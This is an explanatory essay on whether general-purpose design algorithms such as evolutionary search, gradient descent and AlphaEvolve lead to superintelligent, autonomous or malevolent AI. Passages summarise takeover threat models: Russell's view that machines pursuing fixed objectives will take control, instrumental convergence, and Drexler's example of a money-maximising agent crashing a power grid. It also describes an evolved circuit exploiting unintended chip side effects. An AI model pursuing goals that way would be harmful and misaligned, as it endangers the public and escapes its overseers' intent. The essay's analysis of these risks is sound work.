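# Do General-Purpose Design Algorithms Lead to Superintelligent, Autonomous or Malevolent AI?

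## The claim and its terms

A general-purpose design algorithm is a procedure that searches for solutions, or learns them, in many different domains. Its users must supply a way to write down candidate solutions and a way to score them. The same procedure can then work on antennas, computer chips, mathematical proofs, programs or other AI systems. People tend to treat skill at design as a mark of intelligence, so those who believe a method can design almost anything may easily come to think that the method, or something it builds, will outthink people, act on its own or turn on them.

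The claim under examination is that this step is a mistake. Put exactly:

An algorithm's ability to design systems in any domain does not show that the algorithm, or anything it designs, is superintelligent, autonomous or malevolent.

A superintelligent system far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions over time without a human approving each step. Malevolence means wanting to harm others for its own sake, rather than harming them as a means to something else or through indifference.

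A system can have one of these properties without the others. A thermostat runs a heating system for years without anyone approving each switch, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts it as an agent, an entity that perceives and acts, though nobody considers it intelligent. A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else. An article in ScienceNordic on the views of Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, also distinguishes autonomy from AI and identifies autonomy as what people should fear. Since the claim has two subjects (the algorithm and its product) and three properties, it rejects six separate inferences, and evidence about one may have no bearing on the others.

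The claim is also weaker than it may sound, because it rejects an inference without promising safety. Someone can accept it fully and still expect the next large AI system to be dangerous for other reasons. A product can also do great harm without any of the three properties, as a badly designed bridge does when it collapses.

### Four things that "AI" runs together

Much of the confusion starts with the word "AI". In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Philip Boucher (2019) observed that people use it both for self-replicating robots that might exist centuries from now and for tools that help doctors find cancer early. Even within a single project, the word can refer to four different things. Suppose an engineering firm wants a footbridge over a river. Its program generates layouts of steel members, and a structural simulator calculates how much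 each layout would weigh and sag. The program keeps the better layouts, varies them and repeats the process overnight to produce a drawing.

- The algorithm is the loop of generating, scoring and varying. It contains nothing about bridges. With a different format for candidates and a different scorer it would design an antenna.
- The design process is everything around the loop: the engineers who chose the span, the loads and the budget, the computing power, and the evaluator, which is whatever computes the score (here the simulator). A lot of what looks like the algorithm's skill sits in this part. If the simulator leaves out wind, the search will happily settle on a light bridge that sways.
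- The product is the drawing, which does nothing at all. In other projects the product is a program or a trained model, and those can do things once somebody runs them.
- The deployment is what people then do with the product, where, and with what powers. The drawing can go into a drawer or over the river. A trained model can answer questions in a chat window, or it can hold the password to a company's bank account.

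The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes much the same distinctions for machine learning. He separates the development process, the training system and the resulting agent, and argues that each has its own implementation and implicit goals. In automatic translation, for instance, some systems develop a translator's architecture, others train the translator, and the finished translator translates sentences for the public.

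The separation matters because danger can enter at one point and not the others. In a case Drexler calls unpleasantly realistic, someone gives an ordinary learning algorithm read and write access to the internet and sets it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might find that crashing a power grid raises the value of a bet against a company's shares. Another team could use the same algorithm to train a game player. The two systems would differ in their objectives, which people chose in the design process, and in their access, which people granted in deployment.

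Drexler also concedes that developers can merge the levels. A company may keep training a model on its experience while customers use it, or have a deployed model write the code that trains its successor. The four parts are still distinct concepts, but a safety check on one part will not stay valid for long because the others keep changing that part.

### What the algorithms do

Optimisation is the search for the candidate with the best score. If X is the set of allowed candidates and the objective f gives each candidate x a score f(x), the aim is to find the x in X with the largest f(x). For the footbridge, x is a list of numbers giving the position and thickness of each steel member. The score f(x) might be the weight with a minus sign in front, plus a heavy penalty for any layout that sags too far. A search can find higher scores by changing candidates at random and keeping the improvements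 or, where f is smooth, by calculating which small changes raise the score fastest. Either way, the river, the pedestrians and the town's budget affect the result only to the extent that the engineers included them in f or X. Russell points out that the same pattern is common outside AI, where control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility.

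A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". Training is optimisation over the parameters. In supervised learning, which Russell describes as the most common form, developers feed the network examples with known answers, measure its error L, and shift every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

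θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for a small step size. The developers repeat the step many times to produce a trained network. One Google translation system that Drexler discusses had 278 million parameters and covered 12 language pairs. No programmer wrote grammar rules into it, and Drexler accepts that networks of this kind are opaque and may remain so. Their developers can therefore understand the training algorithm completely but the resulting network rather poorly.

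A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a sequence. To produce text, a program runs the model repeatedly, adding a predicted word to the sequence each time. This training rewards only prediction, but predicting a very large and varied body of text well draws on grammar, facts and some reasoning, so the model acquires abilities that nobody specified in the training objective. Companies usually then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

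Part of that further training is often reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets no correct answers to copy. It acts in an environment, real or simulated, and receives a number called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the learner's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that the actions that led to high rewards become more frequent. The objective is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

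where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It is easy to read this as a description of a creature that craves reward. Drexler objects that reward is a signal for steering the training. The training system runs agents, records what happens and updates them, and an agent that collects reward is, from the training system's side, a cost. He is right about the training system. It doesn't follow that the trained network will be indifferent to reward, and researchers disagree about what such training instils.

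### Three readings of "automatically"

The claim is meant to answer the fear that a flexible enough learning method will lead to dangerous machines. People often say this will happen "automatically", by which they mean at least three things, and each needs a different reply.

Read as a claim of logical necessity, the statement means that every general-purpose design algorithm must be superintelligent, autonomous or malevolent, or must have products that are. The bridge program is a counterexample, because it scores layouts, prints a drawing and halts. If that program seems too simple to count as general-purpose, reinforcement learning is another counterexample. Drexler notes that researchers have used it to design the architecture of image-recognition networks, and a network that labels pictures has no plans. The logical reading is therefore false, and it is hard to find a serious author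 who defends it.

On the "by default" reading, developers who use general-purpose methods with ordinary care and commercial motives will usually produce dangerous systems unintentionally, unless they take special precautions. This is a claim about what tends to happen, so even a hundred harmless bridge programs would not refute it. Russell holds a strong version. He thinks it "almost inevitable" that machines will take control if developers keep building ever more capable ones to pursue fixed objectives. He adds that the machines need not wake up and invent their own purposes, because in his scenario people give them their objectives.

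Drexler takes nearly the opposite view of default practice. He says that machine translation systems naturally stay focused on translation because they are trained for it, however much they know about the world. But he calls it an open question how many other tasks are like this. That question has become more pressing since he wrote about the dedicated translators of around 2016 to 2018. Many people now translate with language models that also write software and operate other programs, so it is much harder to say what "the task" is.

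The remaining reading concerns the long run under competition. Even if autonomy is optional and careful developers can leave it out, firms and governments that hand more decisions to machines may overtake those that keep a person in the loop. Most of the important systems could then become autonomous even though few people wanted that outcome. The cause would be deployment and the pressures on the people responsible for it, much more than the properties of the algorithm. Drexler expects competition to give leaders little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, because quality matters more than speed in strategy and senior people like to keep their authority. He grants that competition can favour machine control of tactical choices, where speed is often critical.

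The main dispute is over the default and competitive readings. Neither follows from the flexibility of an algorithm, so defending either requires further premises about what training instils or how organisations behave. A sceptic who refutes the logical reading still has to address these two.

### Who is on which side

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual case for danger and trace its parts to a few authors. The earliest is Irving John Good, a British mathematician who wrote in 1965 about machines that improve their own intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who regards true AI as "utterly implausible", also starts from Good in his essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (in 2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*) contributed the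 thesis of instrumental convergence, that very different final goals favour the same means. Russell contributed the point that objectives are difficult to state correctly. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish this case from accidents and deliberate misuse, which can be catastrophic even if the AI system has no goals that conflict with human interests.

On the other side, Drexler offers the most developed version of the claim. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, with agents as one optional kind of product. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker focus on malevolence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks blames the worry on a failure to distinguish real advances in one aspect of AI from the enormous job of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) cite his remark in *AI Risk Skepticism*,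 a survey that sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of mistake they think each one makes.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London who spoke at the same workshop as Pinker, agrees with Drexler only in part. In his essay in Bentley, Brundage and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018), the Spanish edition of the workshop's collection, he likens today's AI to the gears and springs in a mechanical device and writes that there is no evidence that a superintelligence, if anyone could build one, would want to hurt people. So far he and Drexler agree. But Bentley's main reason for calm is that no single method suits every problem, so engineers must invent a new structure for each new kind of challenge. Drexler accepts that a single method can be general but denies that danger follows from this. Every demonstration that one method works across many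 domains therefore counts against Bentley's main reason but does not affect Drexler's position.

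## What makes a design algorithm general-purpose

A problem small enough to do by hand shows how one procedure can serve many domains. Take a square sheet of card, 30 cm on each side. If someone cuts a square of side x out of every corner and folds up the flaps, the result is an open box with a volume, in cubic centimetres, of

V(x) = x(30 − 2x)²

The design problem is to choose the x that makes V largest.

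### Trial and selection

An evolutionary algorithm, which is modelled on natural selection, starts from a representation, a way of writing candidates down. Here a candidate is a number of centimetres between 0 and 15. The program generates a few at random, scores each one with V, keeps the best and discards the rest. It then makes variants of the survivors, for example by randomly adding or subtracting 1 or 2 cm, and repeats the cycle. The run below keeps two of four candidates in every round.

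| Round | Candidates (volume in cm³) | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm (1,352), 8 cm (1,568), 11 cm (704), 14 cm (56) | 8 and 2 |
| 2 | 8 cm (1,568), 2 cm (1,352), 9 cm (1,296), 4 cm (1,936) | 4 and 8 |
| 3 | 4 cm (1,936), 8 cm (1,568), 3 cm (1,728), 6 cm (1,944) | 6 and 4 |

After eight calculations of V, the best box has x = 6 cm and holds 1,944 cm³. The true maximum is 2,000 cm³, at x = 5 cm, which one more variation could reach by chance. Half of the variants (9 cm and 3 cm) were worse than their parents, and the only way for the program to detect this was to score them. The 6 cm box descends from the 8 cm box, which was the runner-up in round two. Such programs usually keep more than one survivor because a runner-up can lead to a better design.

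Like the footbridge program's loop, this one is general-purpose because it leaves two slots open, the representation and the evaluator, and people fill them.

The choice of representation and evaluator limits what the search can do. Searching over the cut size x can't produce a box with a lid, because x can't describe one. The evaluator has to be practical to run many times, which is easy with a formula and hard with a crash test. Similar candidates also need to have similar scores. If someone shuffled the volumes at random among the cut sizes, finding that 4 cm scores well would not help predict the score for 5 cm, and the search would do no better than random guessing.

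Variation doesn't have to be blind, though. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the changes.

### Following the slope

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, replaces random variation with a calculation. For the box, calculus gives the slope of the volume at any x:

V′(x) = (30 − 2x)(30 − 6x)

At x = 2 the slope is 468, so the volume rises at a rate of 468 cm³ per centimetre of cut. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size of 0.002 and moves x that far uphill. This is the same as moving downhill on −V, just as training moves downhill on error. Three steps take x from 2 to 2.94, 3.53 and 3.94, and the volume from 1,352 to 1,709, 1,858 and 1,927 cm³. From x = 8, where the slope is −252, the same rule reduces x towards 5.

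Following the slope is only slightly better than trial and selection when there is one number to adjust, but the advantage grows with the number of parameters. In a network with hundreds of millions of them, one calculation of the slope shows which way to adjust every parameter, while the effects of random changes to that many numbers would mostly cancel out.

Gradient descent requires a score that has a slope. A program's score has no slope with respect to its text, since changing one character may do nothing or may break everything, so people who search for programs often use the evolutionary loop instead. Both methods can also get stuck on a design that is better than all similar designs but much worse than a less similar one.

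### What the universality theorems prove

Neither method is guaranteed to find a good answer, although mathematicians have proved several results with "universal" in the name that can be mistaken for such a guarantee.

The universal approximation theorems concern neural networks. A network with one input and one hidden layer computes

g(x) = c₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + c_N σ(w_N x + b_N)

where σ is a fixed S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and the c, w and b are the parameters. George Cybenko (in 1989) and Kurt Hornik (in 1991) proved versions of the following statement, which also holds for many inputs. For any continuous function f on a bounded range, and any tolerance ε however small, some N and some parameters keep g within ε of f over the whole range.

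This is easy to see with one input. A large w makes the S-curve nearly a sudden step. A step up followed by a step down makes a bump, and a row of bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. Copying the box's volume curve to within 10 cm³ this way takes about 675 bumps, because the curve climbs by as much as 900 cm³ per centimetre and each bump can be only about 0.022 cm wide. An equally fine grid over ten measurements would need 675¹⁰ cells, or about 2 × 10²⁸.

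The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but it does not establish how large the network must be in practice, whether gradient descent will find those parameters, or whether a limited set of examples is enough to identify f. A printed table listing 675 volumes can approximate f equally well over this range, and nobody would call the table intelligent.

Even so, people do argue from these theorems that machines can achieve general intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay claiming that such intelligence is impossible, treats this argument as one of two main objections it must answer. The objection is weak on its own, because the right parameters could exist without anyone ever finding them.

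Leonid Levin's universal search can be applied to any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution, such as factoring a large number. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of length ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the computing time. The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to no more than one. Whenever a program prints a candidate solution, the search checks it, and it stops at the first one that passes.

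Suppose that some program of ℓ bits, unknown to anyone, finds and checks the answer in t steps. Since it gets a share 2^−ℓ of the time, the search finishes after at most about

2^ℓ × t

steps. The remarkable part is that the factor 2^ℓ stays the same as the problem grows, because a factoring program is no longer for a number of ten thousand digits than for one of ten. In the theorist's sense the search is therefore as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant.

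The problem is the constant, which doubles with each additional bit of program length. It is 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a dozen characters of ordinary text. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for each step the 100-bit program takes. Useful programs are thousands or millions of bits long.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the approach from finding answers to choosing actions. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown environment and receives observations and rewards. It considers every program q that might be generating what it observes, drops those that do not reproduce the history so far, and follows the policy π that maximises

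Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q) V(π, q)

where ℓ(q) is the length of q and V(π, q) is the total reward that π would collect, up to some fixed horizon, if q were the real environment. Shorter explanations count for more. If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit the history, the 10-bit one gets eight times the weight, so AIXI will act on the other only where more than eight times as much reward is at stake. Hutter and Shane Legg later built a measure of intelligence on the same weighting.

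No computer can run AIXI, however much time it has. To drop the right programs, it would have to determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer questions of this kind for all programs. Engineers can build approximations, but AIXI's guarantee does not apply to them.

AIXI is also an agent only because Hutter defined it as one. In *Godseed*, the AI researcher Eray Özkural (2014) complains that people treat AIXI as the only way to formulate a general AI system, when a program that only answers questions could be just as intelligent. Levin's search supports his point at least on scope, because it covers every problem with a checkable answer but only prints one solution and halts.

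### No free lunch

The universality theorems make general methods look better than they are. A theorem from the 1990s has the opposite effect. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of candidates X and a finite set of scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score to each candidate. A search algorithm a is any rule that looks at the candidates and scores seen so far and picks a new candidate to try. Let d be the list of scores, in order, that the algorithm has seen after m trials. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

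Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible f. Whatever list of scores one hopes to see, all algorithms are equally likely to produce it when every problem counts the same.

Three candidates and two scores are enough to show the theorem at work. Call the candidates A, B and C, and let each score either 0 (low) or 1 (high). There are 2³ = 8 possible problems, which can be written as the scores of A, B and C in order:

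000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111

A search that tries A and then B misses the high score only on 000 and 001, so it succeeds on six of the eight problems. A more elaborate search might start at C, then try A if C is low and B if C is high. It misses only on 000 and 010, so it also succeeds on six. No rule can do better, because seeing one score gives no information about the others. For example, once a search has seen that A is low, four problems remain (000, 001, 010 and 011), and B and C are each high in two of them.

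The tie between search algorithms depends on counting each candidate only once. Many real programs revisit candidates, but Wolpert and Macready leave out the repeats because they would distort the comparison. They also leave out running time. Under these conditions, a program that climbs towards high scores finds them no faster, averaged over all problems, than one that deliberately heads for low scores or one that searches at random. Any algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

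### Bentley's use of the theorem

Bentley uses this theorem to argue that each new kind of problem needs a new structure, which is his main reason for not being alarmed about AI. In the collection by Bentley and colleagues, he makes this claim the second of three "laws" of AI and cites the theorem as proof that no algorithm outperforms all others on all problems. He adds that no mathematics predicts what a new structure will be able to do, so engineers can only use trial and error, and they must add each structure without disrupting what already works. He concludes that a single approach cannot produce a general-purpose intelligence.

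He also wrote, as evidence, that no existing AI could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, run a robot down a busy street, wash dishes and plan a company's investments. STOA (2017), the European Parliament's science and technology assessment body, summarised his workshop talk as claiming that AI "does not, and will never" have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity.

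The argument has a gap, because even if no method is the best at everything, one method may still be very good at nearly everything people need. For example, a method that came second on each of a thousand problems, behind a different specialist each time, would be consistent with the theorem and extremely useful.

Bentley also treats the structure that solves a problem and the procedure that produces it as the same thing. By 2018 engineers were already using the same gradient step to train speech recognisers and video-game players, though the trained networks differed, as his second law requires. His own comparison with the brain also supports this distinction, because he credits the brain's different neural structures for seeing, moving and remembering to evolution, which is a single procedure of variation and selection. We would expect a good general-purpose design algorithm to produce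 specialised structures.

The theorem Bentley uses also appears in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two co-authors. The paper applies it to definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality, and recommends specialised systems that adapt quickly. When LeCun publicly attacked the idea of general intelligence in late 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was confusing "general" with "universal". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that the theorem limits any finite system. The two seem to disagree less about the mathematics than about what "general" should mean. If it means equally good on every conceivable problem, then no system is general, and neither are humans.

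### Which problems people actually have

The obvious reply to Bentley is that real problems are not a fair sample of all possible functions. Suppose A, B and C lie in a row and nearby candidates tend to score alike, so that the zigzag problems 010 and 101 never come up. A search that tries A and then B finds the high score in four of the remaining six problems. A search that tries the two ends, A and then C, finds it in five, failing only on 000. Over all eight problems the two searches still tie at six, because the first succeeds on both zigzags and the second on only one. But since the zigzags never come up, the second search does better in practice.

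Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives a problem in the set. The six problems above fail this test because a shuffle turns 001 into 010, which is not one of the six.

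Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. With three candidates and two scores, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With four candidates, only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed. For example, if the folded box's volumes are shuffled among the cut sizes, the result no longer describes the volume of any physical box.

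There is another reason to think the flat average covers mostly problems that nobody could have. A design with 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ candidates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the only way to write down a typical function on them is as a table with an entry for each candidate. Any evaluator an engineer can run is a program of modest length, and such programs compute only a tiny and unusually orderly fraction of the functions in the average.

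Some real problems satisfy the condition. One example is a lock with 10,000 combinations that gives no sign of a near miss and whose combination a machine picked at random. Every search that avoids repeats needs about 5,000 tries on average, and choosing the order more cleverly doesn't reduce that. Designers of good ciphers aim for the same property. If a person chose the combination, however, birthdays are more likely than other numbers, so a search that tries them early needs fewer tries on average. The same general-purpose search may be excellent at boxes and hopeless at locks because the problems differ.

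Wolpert and Macready accept that practitioners never face a flat distribution of problems. They deny that this is enough to justify any particular algorithm. If P(f) is the probability that problem f comes up, then the chance of seeing the scores d is

P(d | m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f)

One factor in each term describes the algorithm and the other describes the world. Performance depends on how well the two match. A world consisting only of zigzags isn't flat either, but trying the two ends would be the wrong choice there. Averaged over all possible distributions P(f), the algorithms perform equally well again. So a complete reply to Bentley has to include both that the world has structure and that this method suits that structure. The second part is a claim about the world that someone must test.

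*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that any claim that a system learns in general presupposes some structured range of tasks. This is correct, but it undermines general methods much less than Bentley's conclusion does, because a restricted range can still include antennas, chips, proofs and most of the work engineers do.

The theorem has little to do with machines in particular, as an example in Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows. Scientists often choose between prediction methods by cross-validation: they hold back part of the data and pick the method that best predicts that part. A rival who uses the same data and methods but always picks the method that predicts worst would do just as well on average over all possible problems.

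Wolpert grants that it is hard to construct cases in which the rival performs better, and hard to imagine a scientist who would follow him. He regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, so if the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule out science as a general method for people. Neither is guaranteed to work in every conceivable world, but both can work in this one.

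Bentley's third law, that intelligence requires exhaustive testing, has a similar problem. He points out that a system that sorts objects by one feature with ten values has ten cases to get right, one with two such features has a hundred, and one with a hundred features has 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many to test. But this argument depends on success in one case being no evidence about the next, much as the flat average does. Where similar cases behave alike, testing a sample gives good evidence about the rest. Bentley's argument is stronger for safety-critical systems, where a single untested combination can kill someone and good average behaviour is not enough.

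He is also right that specialisation helps. Wolpert estimates that researchers have spent thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of person-years on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), and presumably their algorithms now fit the instances they care about. A general method that starts from nothing would probably do worse on those instances. General competence may also be hard for reasons unrelated to flat averages. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, notes that institutions and teams of people with computers have blind spots too, and asks whether the usual explanations for each are symptoms of one wider difficulty. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is a hypothesis about the world, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't support it.

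A design algorithm with universal scope can therefore be either useless or formidable in practice. Levin's search will solve any problem whose answer a computer can check, but it would take longer than human history to rediscover a program a dozen characters long. Gradient descent on a large network has no comparable guarantee, but it may do extremely well on tasks that suit its biases. People have to run it to find out which tasks those are.

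## What general-purpose design algorithms have built

General-purpose searches have produced working designs since the 1990s, so we can check the claim against real products. Useful questions about each product are whether it beats human designs, in how many domains, whether it acts on its own, and who supplied the objective.

### An antenna and a circuit

In March 2006 NASA launched ST5, a mission of three small satellites. An evolutionary algorithm had designed some of their antennas. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center represented each candidate design as a list of instructions for extending and bending a wire. They scored each one by simulating how well it would send and receive in the required directions. The winning design looked like a badly bent paperclip. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team changed the scoring method and evolved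 a new antenna in about a month.

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had run a stranger experiment ten years earlier. His candidates were strings of bits that set the wiring of a chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock signal to keep time. Thompson tested each candidate on the chip itself rather than in simulation, playing the tones and measuring the output voltage. After a few thousand rounds, the search had produced a circuit that could tell the tones apart.

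Thompson had trouble explaining how the circuit worked. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit perform worse. It also worked less well on another part of the same chip, or when the temperature changed much. Apparently it relied on electrical side effects in that particular piece of silicon, which digital designers normally try to suppress. Thompson had not foreseen this, but his score allowed it because he measured performance on one chip and gave no credit for working on others.

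Engineers would have struggled to match either product under the same constraints, but each does only one thing. The antenna radiates, and the circuit raises or lowers a voltage. Neither takes any step that a person could approve or refuse. NASA's engineers set the objectives for the antenna, and Thompson set them for the circuit.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same loop to computer programs. The user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot edit (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The loop then runs as follows.

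1. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt, together with the problem statement and any advice from the user.
2. A language model writes a changed version of the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and gives it a score.
4. The programs with the best scores go into the database and seed the next round.

Most random edits break a program, but a language model usually writes valid code and can use techniques from its training text. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

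*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why searching among programs can help even when the user wants something other than a program. Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. An ordinary search adds or removes one link at a time and tends to get stuck on a messy, mediocre network. The best network is very regular, so a short program can generate it, while most of the messy ones have no short description. Searching among programs therefore favours orderly solutions. This helps if the problems people have tend to have orderly solutions, but the no-free-lunch theorem implies that it would fail on other problems.

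Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, so users mostly ask AlphaEvolve for programs that search for a good network, rather than for the network itself. They run each program for a fixed time (100 seconds, say) and score it by the best network it finds. One call to the language model can then produce a program that tests millions of candidates at little expense. Each new program starts from the best network found so far, so programs that search broadly tend to score best early in a run, while those specialised in fine-tuning tend to do so later.

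### What it has found

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it on several, and fell short on others.

One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Take a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with

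p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. Mathematicians already had a construction with the same first two terms, so the gain is small. Two other Google DeepMind systems helped to confirm results of this kind: Deep Think derived formulas and proofs, and AlphaProof put one proof into a form that a computer can check.

Some of these mathematicians work for Google DeepMind, but that matters less than usual because anyone can check the results by counting the points in a set. Their claims for AlphaEvolve are also modest. They found it very good at producing results that were already within reach but that nobody had had time to find, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

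Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, covers many more fields. The company credits AlphaEvolve with a 30% cut in one kind of DNA sequencing error and with delivery routes that save a logistics firm over 15,000 km a year. It also raised a neural network's rate of finding workable solutions to a problem in running electricity grids from 14% to over 88%, and helped design the chips on which Google trains its models. All these figures come from the company or its customers. Because the account reports successes without counting failed attempts, it is good evidence that the system can be useful in many fields, but not of how well a typical run goes.

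The method also works without Google's models. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine problem instances. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

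### Chips

Computer architecture is a good field for comparing machine and human designers because it has competitions with fixed rules. One long-running contest concerns the cache, a small, fast memory inside a processor. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines which item to remove.

In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) connected AlphaEvolve to a simulator that such contests use and scored each policy by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. On recorded workloads from Google's data centres, a two-day search produced a policy 8.2% faster than a simple baseline, which discards whatever the processor used least recently. The best human-designed policy was 2.9% faster than the same baseline. The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, report the difference in their summary as a 5.3% gain. On an older benchmark that specialists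 have worked on for years, the search took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

The larger gain probably reflects the workloads as much as the search. The human-designed policy that did best on the old benchmark ran 9.5% slower than the simple baseline on Google's workloads, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

A follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), made a stricter comparison by following the rules of a 2026 championship for prefetchers, the parts of a processor that predict which data it will need next. Within two months, the search produced a prefetcher that beat the championship's human winner by 0.3% on an evaluation set that included workloads the search had not used. The search gained little on processors with several cores, where each simulation is very slow.

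The same approach works on software for chips. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues used it to speed up code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Within 24 hours, on 100 of Google's AI chips, it cut the time for a central step from 10 to 4 milliseconds. The largest single saving came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats in the human experts' version.

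In late 2026 OpenAI reported a different approach, in which a general-purpose language model rewrites the code that describes a chip's circuits. OpenAI says changes proposed by its models reduced the circuit area of two main units of Jalapeño, its first custom chip, by about 13% and 10%. It also reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship graphics processor. All of these figures come from OpenAI, as does the account of what AMD verified, and 14% is the best case. Other companies make comparable claims. For example, Google DeepMind calls its AlphaChip layouts "superhuman", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

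OpenAI's model did more on its own than the other searches, since it used checking software to verify each rewrite before engineers saw the result. This made the design process more autonomous, but the circuit it wrote has no autonomy, and AMD decided which changes to send for manufacture.

On narrow tasks, these products often beat human designs. The algorithm has a broader range than the products it designs. AlphaEvolve has worked on power grids, genomes and delivery routes, but the cache policy it designed can't plan delivery routes.

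### What people contribute

Gupta and colleagues say, fairly, that the two-day search ran without human intervention. But before it began, the researchers chose the workloads, wrote a long prompt and supplied the code of a leading human-designed policy as a starting point. Afterwards they checked by hand that engineers could build the result. "There is still a lot of human guidance," Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware.

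Stating the problem is a large part of this work. Bäuerle and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians for three months and recorded more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. The mathematicians usually launched a short run, saw what was wrong with their description of the problem, and started again.

In one case, a mathematician wanted a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a shape. The original score counted only the planes, so a set of six that could almost be reduced to five scored the same as a set of six that was nowhere close. The score therefore gave the search no signal of progress. The mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team then devised a score that gave partial credit for the edges cut and a heavy penalty for those missed.

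Small hints can matter just as much. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets related to Kakeya sets, in a case where mathematicians already knew of a good construction. At first it found only much worse ones. When they told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it came close almost at once and eventually reached that size. They also found that experts on a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

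This shows that the objective comes from people, but they may not always have to do so much of the work. In the system Bäuerle and colleagues studied, a language model already drafts the starting program and the evaluator from a short description, and the mathematician corrects the draft. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they'd had to write the code themselves.

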